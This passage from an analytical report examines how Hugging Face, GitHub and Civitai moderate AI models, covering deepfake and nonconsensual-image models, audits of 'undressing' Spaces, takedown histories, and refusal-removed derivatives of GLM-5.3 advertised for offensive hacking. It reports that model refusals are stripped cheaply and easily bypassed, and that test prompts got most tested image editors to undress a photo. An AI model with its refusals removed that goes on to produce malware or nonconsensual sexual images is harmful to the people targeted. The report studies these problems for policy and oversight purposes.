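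Someone could teach the model the missing material by fine-tuning, but that should be harder than removing refusals because they would have to collect good examples of hacking and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and could not push it past OpenAI's "High" threshold, which offers some support for this.

The effect on Kimi was modest, though, since a score of 81% is still far above its predecessor's 33%. Much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells partly for writing code. A model with internet access could also look up some of what it lacks. Biology may be better suited to filtering, because fewer users need the dangerous parts.

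Filtering also weakens the model for honest users, such as a security team testing its own network, and they can't switch it off. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools for defence, so it gave GLM-5.3 extra practice at hacking. Z.ai then relied on the model's refusals, which Anthropic removed for $4,400.

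## What model hubs prohibit and how they enforce it

Hugging Face's staff decide whether people can download a model from their site after a tool like Heretic has altered it, though they can't undo the changes. The staff of GitHub and Civitai make similar decisions about what their users upload. All three companies ban sexual images of real people who haven't consented, but have hosted tools for making them.

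### The written rules

Hugging Face launched its hub without terms of service or a content policy. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces how it added them. The first terms, in May 2021, banned little more than unlawful or misleading content. In August 2022, two months after a dispute over a model trained on hateful forum posts, the company published rules for comments and discussions, but for models it only asked for public feedback. It had no rules for models until June 2023.

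Hugging Face's 2023 rules banned hate speech, harassment, malware and sexual content involving minors, along with content promoting weapons development, self-harm, gambling or plagiarism. The company called consent a core value in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), applying it both to what users see and to how content represents people.

At that time, the list of prohibited content also included "Content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover a model of a real person even if nobody used it to make a sexual image. Hugging Face appears to have dropped that line. A later version of the policy, held by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, still bans sexual content "created without explicit consent". But 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* reports that nothing in the policy explicitly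 forbids a model that recreates someone's likeness. In the archived version, Hugging Face still promises to treat consent as a value when it moderates content outside the listed categories. A woman whose photographs are turned into a model can appeal to that value, but she no longer has a clear rule to cite.

Hugging Face also bans content that breaches a model's licence, which in effect lets developers write rules for the hub to enforce. Some licences forbid particular uses, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and Hugging Face has enforced one that forbids political activities. Gorwa and Veale point out that staff have to interpret contested words in licences they didn't write.

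GitHub bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of AI to make sexual content involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. Its staff judge each project "in context" and may consider its settings, marketing, README, the sites it links to, and the kind of help its maintainers give users.

Under GitHub's test, maintainers get some credit for how they behave. The leaders of the deepfake program that Widder and colleagues studied refused to help anyone make pornography, which should count in their favour, although the code works the same for everyone. A developer can also do well on the test by writing a careful README and not mentioning the obvious use.

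Civitai began with almost no moderation, and its staff said they had copied their first terms of service from standard ones for hosting companies. In 2023 it adopted a detailed policy on pictures of real people. "Portraying real people in any mature or suggestive context is strictly prohibited", the company wrote, and it expected pictures of celebrities to show them in clothes that would be acceptable at a conservative high school. Civitai has since banned all models of real people.

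| | Hugging Face | GitHub | Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content showing real people | Banned without explicit consent | Projects that promote making it without consent are banned | Banned since 2023 |
| Non-sexual models of real people | No explicit ban | No ban in its rule on synthetic media | Allowed in 2023, later banned |
| What staff consider | Where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it | The project in context | In 2023, mostly the images on the site |

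Hugging Face and GitHub have stricter written policies than most model hubs. Gorwa and Veale compared 11 hubs in November 2023, and only these two had policies that explicitly covered more than a model's outputs and uses.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than content such as photographs because a model is both content and a tool. A moderator at a social network can look at a photograph and decide whether it breaks the rules. Once the network removes it, software can recognise and block exact copies.

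A model is content in the sense that people can extract some of its training data. GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a simple prompt makes a model reproduce an illegal image, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that image. But a model can also combine what it has learned into something that was never in the data, such as audio of a real person saying words they never said. Moderators can't detect this ability by inspecting the model file, and they often can't see the training data either.

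A hub could record a fingerprint of a banned model file and block exact copies. Uploaders could easily evade the block by quantizing the model or training it a little further, since either would change the fingerprint.

Since a model is also a tool, moderators have to decide which of its uses matter. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three bases for a moderation decision and compare them to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

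| Basis for a decision | Evidence a moderator needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The model's name, description and example images | Uploaders can hide what they intend |
| Realised use | Proof that someone has misused the model | People run downloaded models on their own machines |
| Potential use | Tests of what the model can do | Testing is expensive, and many ordinary models can do harm |

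Hugging Face's 2023 list banned some content for what it was "designed" or "created" to do and other content for how people used it. It also banned content that "promotes" certain activities, which could refer to either its intended purpose or its actual use. A newer clause covers potential use by requiring users, before they upload a model, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas associates this clause with Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

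Hubs rely heavily on intended use because it takes the least work to judge, but people with the worst intentions have the most reason to hide them. In 2023, for example, Civitai's human moderators reviewed newly generated images from models marked as representing a real person or a minor, but uploaders decided whether to mark their own models.

Checking how each model might be used would take more staff than some hubs have. Civitai had fewer than ten reported employees in 2023. Hugging Face is much larger, but it has more than 18 million users (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*), and any of them can upload a model. Gorwa and Veale suggest measures that need less staff time, such as scanning model descriptions for keywords and using classifiers to pick out models for people to review. These would miss well-disguised models but find the many that aren't disguised.

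### From a flag to a disabled page

Visitors to Hugging Face can report a model from a menu on its page by picking a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other") and writing an explanation. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the report then opens a public discussion. Reports about comments go to the company's moderation team instead.

Public reports work well for honest mistakes because the model's developer can answer, other users can add what they know, and everyone can see what happened. But a woman who finds a model made to produce nude pictures of her would have to describe the problem in public, on a page run by the person who made the model. Hugging Face's policy also provides for complaints, but she would see the report button first.

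Hugging Face expects repository owners to "make reasonable efforts" to address what people have flagged, according to its 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. Staff can also step into the discussion. In *Illegal or restricted content*, for example, a staff member named no-mad told the owner of a Space that Hugging Face had received several reports about the Space's content. no-mad acknowledged that the owner might not control how people used the Space, but wrote that "as the provider of the service, you are responsible".

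no-mad asked the owner to add guardrails and warned that Hugging Face might otherwise "take action on the Space". The message also recommended that the owner consider not storing every picture the Space produced. This would reduce the amount of illegal material on Hugging Face's servers, but people could go on making the same pictures and saving them elsewhere. It would also leave less evidence of what they had made.

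If the discussion doesn't solve the problem, Hugging Face has several options short of removing the model. The table shows them as the company described them in 2023.

| Measure | Who has to act | What a visitor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| "Not For All Audiences" tag | Anyone can propose it, but the owner has to accept it | Click through a warning and use the page as normal |
| Lower visibility | Hugging Face | Open the page, though it is less prominent in trending lists and feeds |
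| Gating | The owner, at Hugging Face's request | Download the model after accepting conditions or getting permission |
| Making the model private | The owner, at Hugging Face's request | Nothing, unless the owner grants access |
| Disabling access | Hugging Face | Nothing on that page |

Hugging Face can also suspend or close the owner's account. Measures milder than removal make sense for a developer who has published something useful but risky, such as a model for studying hate speech. Gorwa and Veale found that hubs generally prefer these milder measures when a model might have a beneficial use.

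Gating is the most substantial of the milder measures, but its effect depends on the model's owner. A careful owner can read each request and refuse some, while others let in everyone who ticks a box and shares their contact details. Gorwa and Veale, writing when hubs didn't verify those details, suggest that such a gate could amount to "friction theatre". Gating also makes little sense when the owner uploaded the model in order to spread it, since the owner decides who gets access.

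Most of these steps therefore assume that the owner means well. When the owner doesn't, the useful options are disabling the model and closing the account, which Hugging Face can do without the owner's help. Outsiders can't easily tell how often it does either. After a news site sent the company links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

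### Counting models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the deepfake models that hubs were hosting despite their rules. These models are image generators fine-tuned to depict an identifiable person. Most are small add-on files that people can train from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

The researchers collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

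To compare the two hubs, the researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 versions of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux, using each version's name and description. The totals below combine their results for the two generators.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Advertised for sexual content | 222 (4.3%) | 397 (3.9%) |
| Made to depict an identifiable person | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |

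About 96% of the models of identifiable people depicted women. The researchers found no mention of consent in any of the model cards they examined. All of these models on Hugging Face probably broke the site's consent rule at the time.

Models of real people were nearly five times as common on Civitai, which allowed them, as on Hugging Face, which didn't. Hugging Face's rule may not be the reason, because Civitai was also much better suited to sharing them. It showed large sample pictures and attracted people who wanted to make images, while Hugging Face mainly served developers. The researchers also used different download thresholds for the two sites and counted only add-on files on Civitai. By July 2025, after Civitai had banned models of real people, 404 Media was reporting 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, which also counts against the rule as an explanation.

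In 2024, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people on its site, but users could upload a model of an actress as long as its sample pictures showed her clothed. This left a large gap, because anyone could then download the model and make sexual images at home. Uploaders seem to have understood this, since they tagged 4,998 of the celebrity models "sexy", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw".

Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the models, for ethical reasons, so their study can't show how many people used them for pornography. Download counts don't show this either, because some people will have wanted a harmless picture of a film star, while others may have made hundreds of abusive images from one download.

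Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic models of minors much better. The researchers found no such models, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. It also removed five to ten models a month. So even a small hub can enforce a rule fairly well if its staff look for violations instead of waiting for reports.

Moderators could act against uploaders as well as individual models. Only 2,804 accounts uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models, and one of them uploaded 975. Gorwa and Veale noticed in 2023 that Civitai seemed reluctant to remove offending users. Closing the busiest accounts wouldn't stop anyone from opening new ones, but it would take less work than judging their models one at a time. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest that hubs require uploaders to state whether the person depicted has consented and to provide evidence,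 so that moderators wouldn't have to guess.

### Where refusal-removed models stand

Hugging Face's rules are even less clear about models whose refusals have been removed. The hub had more than 6,500 of them in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, and its policy doesn't mention removing refusals. The policy does ban models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that answers every request will write malicious code if somebody asks, but its uploader may not have designed it for that purpose.

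If Hugging Face judges models by intended use, it can host a general "uncensored" model but must remove one advertised for attacks. The company seemed to apply this test in October, when it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name ended in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". But the same uploader still offers another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals to anyone who accepts its conditions, and that version's name doesn't mention attacks. If the two models behave alike, which nobody appears to have tested, the takedown changed how the uploader could advertise the model more than what people could download.

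Hugging Face doesn't apply even this test consistently. Another uploader describes a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claims to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. That model appears to violate the ban on models designed to generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed one such model and left others, but got no answer.

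There is a reasonable case for hosting these models. Companies hire people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, work commonly called "offensive security." GitHub has long hosted Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks that security testers use every day. When GitHub removed a researcher's sample attack code in 2021, many security researchers objected. GitHub then adopted a narrow rule against using its servers to deliver malware during an attack.

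Hugging Face's written rule is stricter than GitHub's, but its staff don't seem to enforce it fully, so uploaders can't tell from the policy which models the company will remove. Hugging Face could make this clearer by adopting something like GitHub's rule and openly defending its hosting of attack models, or by removing every model that someone advertises for writing malware.

### Spaces, where the hub also runs the model

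Once people have downloaded a model, Hugging Face can't see what they do with it. But a Space is a demo that runs on Hugging Face's own servers, which process whatever visitors type or upload. Hugging Face could in principle detect misuse as it happens, and it can stop it by switching off the Space. It also has less reason to call itself a neutral library of files.

Bouchaud and Semenzin's audit for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, is the most detailed study of how Hugging Face handles this. They were looking for non-consensual intimate images, in particular pictures that "undress" a real person. On 25 June 2026, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories of generative AI. They then had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video to check whether it included any moderation.

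Only 3%, or about 15 Spaces, had code to check the model's output. None checked the user's request or uploaded picture. A Space's author could have left out moderation because the model itself refuses such requests, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a six-word request to make her topless. Seven complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

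To learn what people ask these tools to do, the researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which looked ordinary and didn't advertise sexual content. Each Space recorded the request and returned an error message instead of making an image. In a week the researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, then used Google's Gemma 4 model to classify them.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
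|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable public figure, so the celebrity models on Civitai are not representative of the people targeted. But the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other people were real, since some users may have uploaded AI-generated pictures.

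The code review and the test of nine editors are good evidence that popular Spaces lacked safeguards. GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code, and the researchers don't give an error rate, but the conclusion would change only if it had missed a great many filters. The audit didn't cover private or gated Spaces. The nine tested editors are the ones a visitor is most likely to find, but they are too few to show much about the thousands of less popular ones.

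The figure of 73% is less certain. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so nobody knows how many people sent the 1,081 requests. Someone who got an error message might have reworded the request and tried again several times, and each version would count. The best-known tools also block requests for these images, which gives people who want them a reason to come to Hugging Face. Bouchaud and Semenzin call their figure a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual use. That is plausible for Spaces that do advertise it, but the share could be lower for ordinary image editors.

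Even a much lower share would be a serious problem. The 53 or so requests that targeted minors came in a single week on a few new Spaces, and any of the seven editors that undressed the test picture might have carried them out.

### Whether Hugging Face could check Spaces itself

Hugging Face's response is known mostly from secondhand reports. A letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), citing the magazine WIRED, reports that the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors had adopted, and was working on it. The company also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform wouldn't be technically possible.

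Hugging Face has some reason not to put a single filter in front of every Space. It hosts 1.5 million Spaces, and their owners can write almost any code they like. One Space might transcribe speech while another colours old photographs, and no single filter could interpret the inputs and outputs of all of them. It would also block some legitimate work.

A week after the audit, AI Forensics announced a different kind of check, which tests what a Space can do, without watching its users. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a program that sends the Space a picture of a clothed person with a request to undress them. One existing tool then checks whether the face in the new picture still matches the original, and another checks whether the new picture is sexual. If the face matches and the picture is sexual, the Space can produce the kind of image that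 Hugging Face bans.

The face comparison matters because Hugging Face allows consensual sexual content. A nudity detector alone would flag a Space that makes erotic pictures of imaginary people, or one that replaces the person in the photograph with somebody who doesn't exist.

Bouchaud and Faddoul also argue that Spaces are similar enough for their program to test. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces trending at the time, 83% used Gradio, a toolkit for building demos that lets other programs send requests in a standard way. In August they ran the program on Hugging Face and found multiple Spaces that could undress people in images, but they don't say how many or how often the program was wrong.

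The researchers admit several weaknesses. Somebody has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A nudity detector misses degrading pictures of clothed people, which some users of the researchers' own Spaces had requested. The program also can't test a tool that makes sexual images of celebrities from a name alone, since there is no original picture to compare. An owner could probably evade the test by recognising the test picture and refusing only that one.

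Testing a Space is a much smaller job than filtering everything people do with it, so the program doesn't disprove Hugging Face's statement. But it makes the statement a weak reason for doing nothing. Hugging Face could find out which popular image editors undress people without also filtering speech-recognition demos. It already scans repositories for malware whenever someone changes them, and it could test image editors on the same schedule. Staff could then send the owner of an offending Space a message like no-mad's before anyone reports abuse, and switch off the Space if the owner ignores it.

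*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the audit to the European Commission, to the media regulator Arcom, and to Pharos, a police service that takes reports of illegal online material.

US Senator Margaret Wood Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July. She asked how the company reviewed Spaces before the public could use them, and how many it had since identified as able to make these images or had removed. She also asked whether it had ever tried to filter requests or scan outputs and, if so, what technical limits had stopped it, and how people can tell Hugging Face that someone has used one of its tools to make sexual images of them.

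Among other questions, Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face what the company, the Space's owner, the model's developer and any outside service each do to prevent misuse. no-mad's message had described the owner's part but not Hugging Face's. Hassan asked for answers by 20 August, and Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published any.

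## Documented removals and the copies that remained

Senator Hassan asked how many image editors Hugging Face had removed. The company hasn't published a total, but outsiders can reconstruct a few removals because Hugging Face often leaves a disabled model's page up with a notice, and its staff sometimes explain the decision in the page's discussion. Disabling a page stops downloads only from that page. People who already have the model keep it and can upload it again.

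### DeepNude, 2019

DeepNude was a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its creator took it off GitHub in 2019 after an outcry in the technology industry. Others soon published copies there, and someone reverse-engineered the underlying model and posted that too.

GitHub disabled these projects after users reported them, and said they violated its acceptable use policy. Its guidelines at the time prohibited posting pornographic content, a rule better suited to images than to software that makes them. Gorwa and Veale found that several DeepNude copies still appeared to be on GitHub in autumn 2023. GitHub had acted quickly on the copies users reported, but it doesn't seem to have kept looking for new ones.

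### GPT-4chan, 2022

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube audience, released GPT-4chan on Hugging Face. He had fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for racism and other extremism. Before the release, he let bots running the model write over 30,000 posts on the same board.

Hugging Face's staff publicly discussed what to do and changed their minds twice. When a user complained about the bots in KCramer's thread *Decision to Post* on the model's page, Clément Delangue replied that, after "a lot of internal debate", the company would keep the model if Kilcher warned people about its problems and the tool for trying it in a web browser stayed off. Commenters pointed out that anyone who wanted to flood a website with abuse would need the weights, which were still available, rather than the browser tool.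 Hugging Face then hurriedly released its gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan, but soon afterwards disabled the model completely.

Hugging Face didn't yet have written rules for models. The notice that replaced the model says that using it to generate harmful content on websites that prohibit bots is misuse. That fairly describes what Kilcher had done, but it doesn't explain why the company abandoned gating so quickly.

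People had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times by then, according to The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, and several had posted copies elsewhere. The Internet Archive's record for one copy, Kilcher's *GPT-4chan Model* (2022), is dated 7 June, four days after Kilcher's video about the project. The gate was supposed to let researchers in and keep others out, but when a Hugging Face user who said they wanted the model for research couldn't load it, someone else in the thread directed them to the Internet Archive copy, which had no gate.

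Further downstream, text-generation-webui, a program for running models at home, also helped people find copies. Its documentation had a page explaining that Hugging Face had shut GPT-4chan down, where else to get the model, and how to load it. The program could also display the model's output in the style of 4chan posts. Hugging Face's decision didn't bind the program's maintainers, who for a while treated it as an installation problem for users to work around. They later deleted the page in a change titled *Revert changes*, without giving a reason.

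### The Xi Jinping singing models, 2023

In 2023 Hugging Face disabled a model and a Space from the account WitchHuntTV. Both appear to have let people generate audio of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing whatever they chose. One of the company's co-founders removed the model, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

In *Ethical issue(s)*, the moderator julien-c gave two reasons for disabling the model "until further review". The developers of so-vits-svc, the voice software used to train the model, prohibit its use for "religious and political activities", and Hugging Face's own rules prohibit impersonating someone without consent. julien-c invited anyone who disagreed to reply.

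The licence argument is shaky. julien-c cited the terms for version 4.1 of the software, but the page for WitchHuntTV's *XiJinPing_Singing* describes a model apparently for version 3. That version may have had the same terms, though julien-c didn't show that it did. A notice on the page also restricted the model to study and prohibited songs insulting Xi, because its creator lived in China and could get into trouble. julien-c gave no examples of political songs made with the model.

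404 Media found that Hugging Face was still hosting models that did essentially the same thing with Joe Biden's voice. The rule against impersonation should have applied equally to both men. Hugging Face had confirmed a few weeks earlier that China was blocking its site, so people in the discussion accused it of trying to please the Chinese government.

A more mundane explanation is that somebody complained about Xi and nobody complained about Biden. Hugging Face's public list of requests, *Takedown notices*, names so-vits-svc as the source of both 2023 requests and of an August 2022 request about another Xi voice model. But there is little evidence behind the list. The folder listing in Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* gives the size of the 2022 notice as 83 bytes, barely enough for one sentence. Gorwa and Veale found that the company had partly redacted the request about the singing model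 and had published no request for the Space. They couldn't tell whether the software's developers, a government or someone else had complained.

GitHub responded differently to a similar demand in 2021, when a Beijing industry association asked it to remove programs that imitated Xi's voice, saying they broke Chinese law. Many were still accessible from Europe when Gorwa and Veale checked, so GitHub had apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

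Nobody seems to have tracked copies of the two WitchHuntTV uploads. Removing those uploads didn't end the dispute. In a separate complaint in *Legal issue(s)*, frankerpy asked Hugging Face to act against another account that used Xi's name and photograph.

### Civitai's models of real people, 2025

Civitai's removal was much larger. In May 2025 the company announced that it would ban all models of real people, under pressure from its card payment processors. According to 404 Media, the processors didn't want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. Civitai promised uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their work. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had been collecting data from the site, found that it deleted at least 50,000 models.

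Users had started to organise before the announcement. Earlier in May, when Civitai first warned that the processors were forcing it to change its policies, a group on Discord, a chat service, began saving models and uploading them to Hugging Face. The group grew to hundreds of members. Some members shared a program, also hosted on Hugging Face, that copied models there in batches.

The archivists gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for an actress's name on Hugging Face wouldn't find them. They built a separate website where visitors could instead look up a model by its old name, its old Civitai address or its SHA256 hash, a file fingerprint. The site showed sample pictures and a link to the copy on Hugging Face.

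404 Media's reporter used the same website to count the copies. Wagner and Cetinic supplied a spreadsheet with the name, address and hash of every deleted model, and the reporter looked these up and followed the links. The reporter found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, about one in ten of those Civitai had deleted. The true number must be higher, because this method could find only copies the archivists had listed. Not all of the 5,000 were made for pornography (two depicted Vladimir Putin, and somebody might want those for satire), but the vast majority depicted female celebrities.

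Civitai's ban probably didn't cause all of this copying. *Model Card for Model Mirror* describes a collection of "interesting models found online, mostly on Civitai" that was already on Hugging Face in 2024. Transformer also found a sexual model of a teenage-looking actress that, by July 2025, had been on the site for almost five months, so somebody uploaded it well before the ban.

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still up more than a week after the article. Transformer then sent the company the addresses of all the models it had reviewed, dozens of which had file names that openly advertised pornography. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of them but left others, including a video model whose description referred to a film released when the actress was 15.

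A few accounts had uploaded much of this material, and Hugging Face didn't ban the ones Transformer had identified. A brief second search found many more such models from the same people. The company's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report what they found. She didn't say whether anyone at Hugging Face was looking for the rest of the Civitai collection. Waiting for reports was a poor way to enforce the policy, since the archivists' website was open to everyone, including Hugging Face's moderators.

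### A GLM-5.3 derivative, October 2026

The most recent case is the GLM-5.3 derivative advertised for offensive hacking, which Hugging Face took down in early October 2026 without giving a public reason.

Whether copies of that exact file survive hardly matters, because the uploader's similar models stayed up. Stokel-Walker found in November that the uploader had updated one of them within the previous few days. The original GLM-5.3 is also still available, and Fasano and colleagues found its refusals easy to get past. The takedown therefore did little to protect attackers' targets beyond removing one convenient download.

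| What was removed | Who decided | Rule or pressure | Reason given | Copies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude, 2019 | Its creator; GitHub for the copies | Public outcry; GitHub's acceptable use policy | GitHub said the copies broke its policy | Several on GitHub four years later |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face | Complaints from researchers; no rule for models yet | Using it to post harmful content with bots is misuse | On the Internet Archive and elsewhere |
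| A model and a Space of Xi singing, 2023 | Hugging Face | The voice software's terms; Hugging Face's own rules | Political use and impersonation without consent | Not known |
| At least 50,000 models of real people, 2025 | Civitai | Payment processors | Pressure from the processors | More than 5,000 on Hugging Face |
| Some of those re-uploads, July 2025 | Hugging Face | A list of addresses from Transformer | None for individual models | Many others from the same accounts |
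| A GLM-5.3 derivative, October 2026 | Hugging Face | Not stated | None | The uploader's similar models stayed up |

### Removals that never made the news

The cases in the table are not typical. Most involved a famous person, a well-known YouTuber or a reporter who sent Hugging Face a list. A 2024 copy of the company's own list of takedown notices has 15 entries covering about two years. Apart from the three from so-vits-svc, most came from companies and rights groups, including Meta, The New York Times, the Pokémon Company and a Danish anti-piracy organisation. GPT-4chan isn't included because the list covers only outside requests, and Hugging Face acted on its own decision in that case.

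Other removals leave little record of what was removed or why. One page headed *Access to this model has been disabled* says only that the content infringed Hugging Face's policy. The uploader hadn't written a model card, so visitors can't tell what the model did or which rule it broke. On another disabled page, the remaining text warns that the model was for testing and that its developer had altered it to give false answers. The model could have been a useful security experiment or dangerous to leave online, but the notice doesn't include enough information to tell which.

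This makes it hard to judge how often copies survive. A model in the news attracts people who want to save it, so copies probably survive less often than the famous cases suggest. But some uploaders of obscure models plan for removal too. The card on a third disabled page told visitors to duplicate the repository and join a Telegram group for new links "incase this goes down", though nobody has published a count of how many did.

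Developers also withdraw their own models, and users have learned to expect it. In *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, one person wrote that Microsoft's speech model VibeVoice was "gone" and passed on a report that Microsoft had also taken down another model, FastContext. The post is hearsay and gives no date or reason for either withdrawal, but the advice that followed, to keep a copy of anything you depend on, was sensible. A Hugging Face account called backups keeps copies for other people. Its 15 models include part of VibeVoice, and its owner asks Hugging Face not to delete the account, arguing that duplicate files take up no extra space in the hub's storage system.

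### Is removal pointless once the weights are public?

Kilcher thought removing GPT-4chan would achieve very little. He argued that older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J could produce the same abuse, and that a harasser would need the code for his bots, which he hadn't released. One commenter on Hugging Face added that anyone could train a replacement.

The Gradient answered that Kilcher had supplied everything except the last step. He had explained the method, released the trained model and published code for running it on a server. Together, these would save a lot of work for a good programmer who knew nothing about AI. That description of the release seems right to me, but it doesn't show that the removal helped, because the archived copy saved a programmer just as much work as the original.

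Later events give some support to both sides. *GPT4chan Series Release* announces two replacement models on Hugging Face, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on posts from 4chan boards other than the one Kilcher had used. But the developer says there were no serious attempts for a long time after the original, so the many imitations that Kilcher's critics feared and his defenders thought inevitable were slow to appear. Hugging Face's decision may have discouraged people, or perhaps few people wanted such a model. The removal came with so much publicity that these explanations are impossible to separate.

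The Civitai case is the best evidence both that removal fails and that it could have worked better. Thousands of models reappeared within about two months, but mostly through a few accounts on Hugging Face, whose policy already banned sexual content made without consent. If Hugging Face had refused to store the files for free, the archivists would have had to pay for storage or persuade volunteers to share the files from their own computers.

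Hugging Face could also have found the copies automatically by comparing its files with the researchers' spreadsheet, which contained the hash of every deleted model. Uploaders can defeat this kind of check by altering a file slightly, but the archivists had a reason not to. Their website let visitors look up models by hash, and altering the files would have made that index useless and left people unable to check that they had the real model. The check would have flagged the Putin models too, so staff would still have had to review the matches, but that is far less work than searching three million repositories.

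The claim that removal is pointless is much more convincing for a model like the GLM-5.3 derivative. To make a difference, Hugging Face would have to take down every copy that has had its refusals removed, and people with the right hardware could still make their own from the original.

### Does removal reduce casual access?

Removal can still matter if it stops people who would have used a model only because it was easy to find. Before the ban, a teenager who wanted fake pictures of an actress could type her name into Civitai and look through sample images. Afterwards, the teenager had to know that an archive existed, find its website, and follow a link to a file called "Test model". Most deleted models also weren't in 404 Media's count.

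Finding the material wasn't much more work, though. Transformer's reporters wrote that it "was not difficult", and the archive's website showed sample pictures just as Civitai had. The archivists had rebuilt the convenient part of Civitai and used Hugging Face only for storage. If Hugging Face had removed the files, the links on the archive's site would have broken, which is another reason to think Hugging Face's inaction mattered more than Civitai's ban.

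Download figures could answer much of this question, but the public ones are too incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues' totals for Civitai's celebrity models average about 430 downloads per model by the end of 2024. There are almost no comparable figures for the copies. Machine Learning Backup, a Hugging Face account that hosts what its owner calls "deleted content that was scraped and backed up", showed about 3,180 downloads for one collection and 20 for another. A collection can hold many models, and the models in these two may not depict real people. GPT-4chan's 1,400 downloads all came before the removal, so they don't show how many people later used the archived copy.

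Hugging Face and Civitai together have the missing download figures. Matching the re-uploaded files to the deleted ones by hash would allow a comparison of each model's monthly downloads before and after the ban. A 90% drop would be a strong argument for removal, even though every file had survived. If downloads hardly changed, the ban would have done little except move the problem to a site with less experience handling it.

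Downloading copies from outside the big hubs also carries a risk of malware, which ordinary users may not want to take. In the Nvidia forum discussion, people were excited about a new search engine for models shared by torrent, a way for users to download files from one another without a central site. One of them called the idea "a real can of worms" and recommended two precautions against malware: archiving the original pages, so that people could check a file's hash against its source, and avoiding older file formats that can run code. The risk probably deters cautious people, including many researchers, more than it deters anyone set on making abusive pictures.

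The argument for keeping GPT-4chan also rested partly on its usefulness to researchers. Delangue thought the model was useful because it beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and so exposed a weakness in the test. The Gradient gave this result little weight because all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, and training on random text might also have raised the score. It accepted that the model could help people build hate speech detectors, but pointed out that Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for access. Removing GPT-4chan therefore sacrificed little research value, and the public lost less than it did when the Xi model was removed, since many people have a legitimate reason to make political satire.

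Hubs also have to choose between being fair to uploaders and removing a model fast enough to be effective. Civitai warned its users in advance, and they used the time to save the models. Hugging Face spent several days debating GPT-4chan while the downloads continued. With the Xi model, julien-c disabled access first and invited objections afterwards. I think that order is better for a model of a private person made for pornography, because Hugging Face can restore a model it removed by mistake but can't retrieve the copies people made while it was deciding. This only works if somebody then reviews the decision. The two people who replied to julien-c both asked why models of other politicians were still up, and neither got an answer in the thread.

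## What the law asks of each layer

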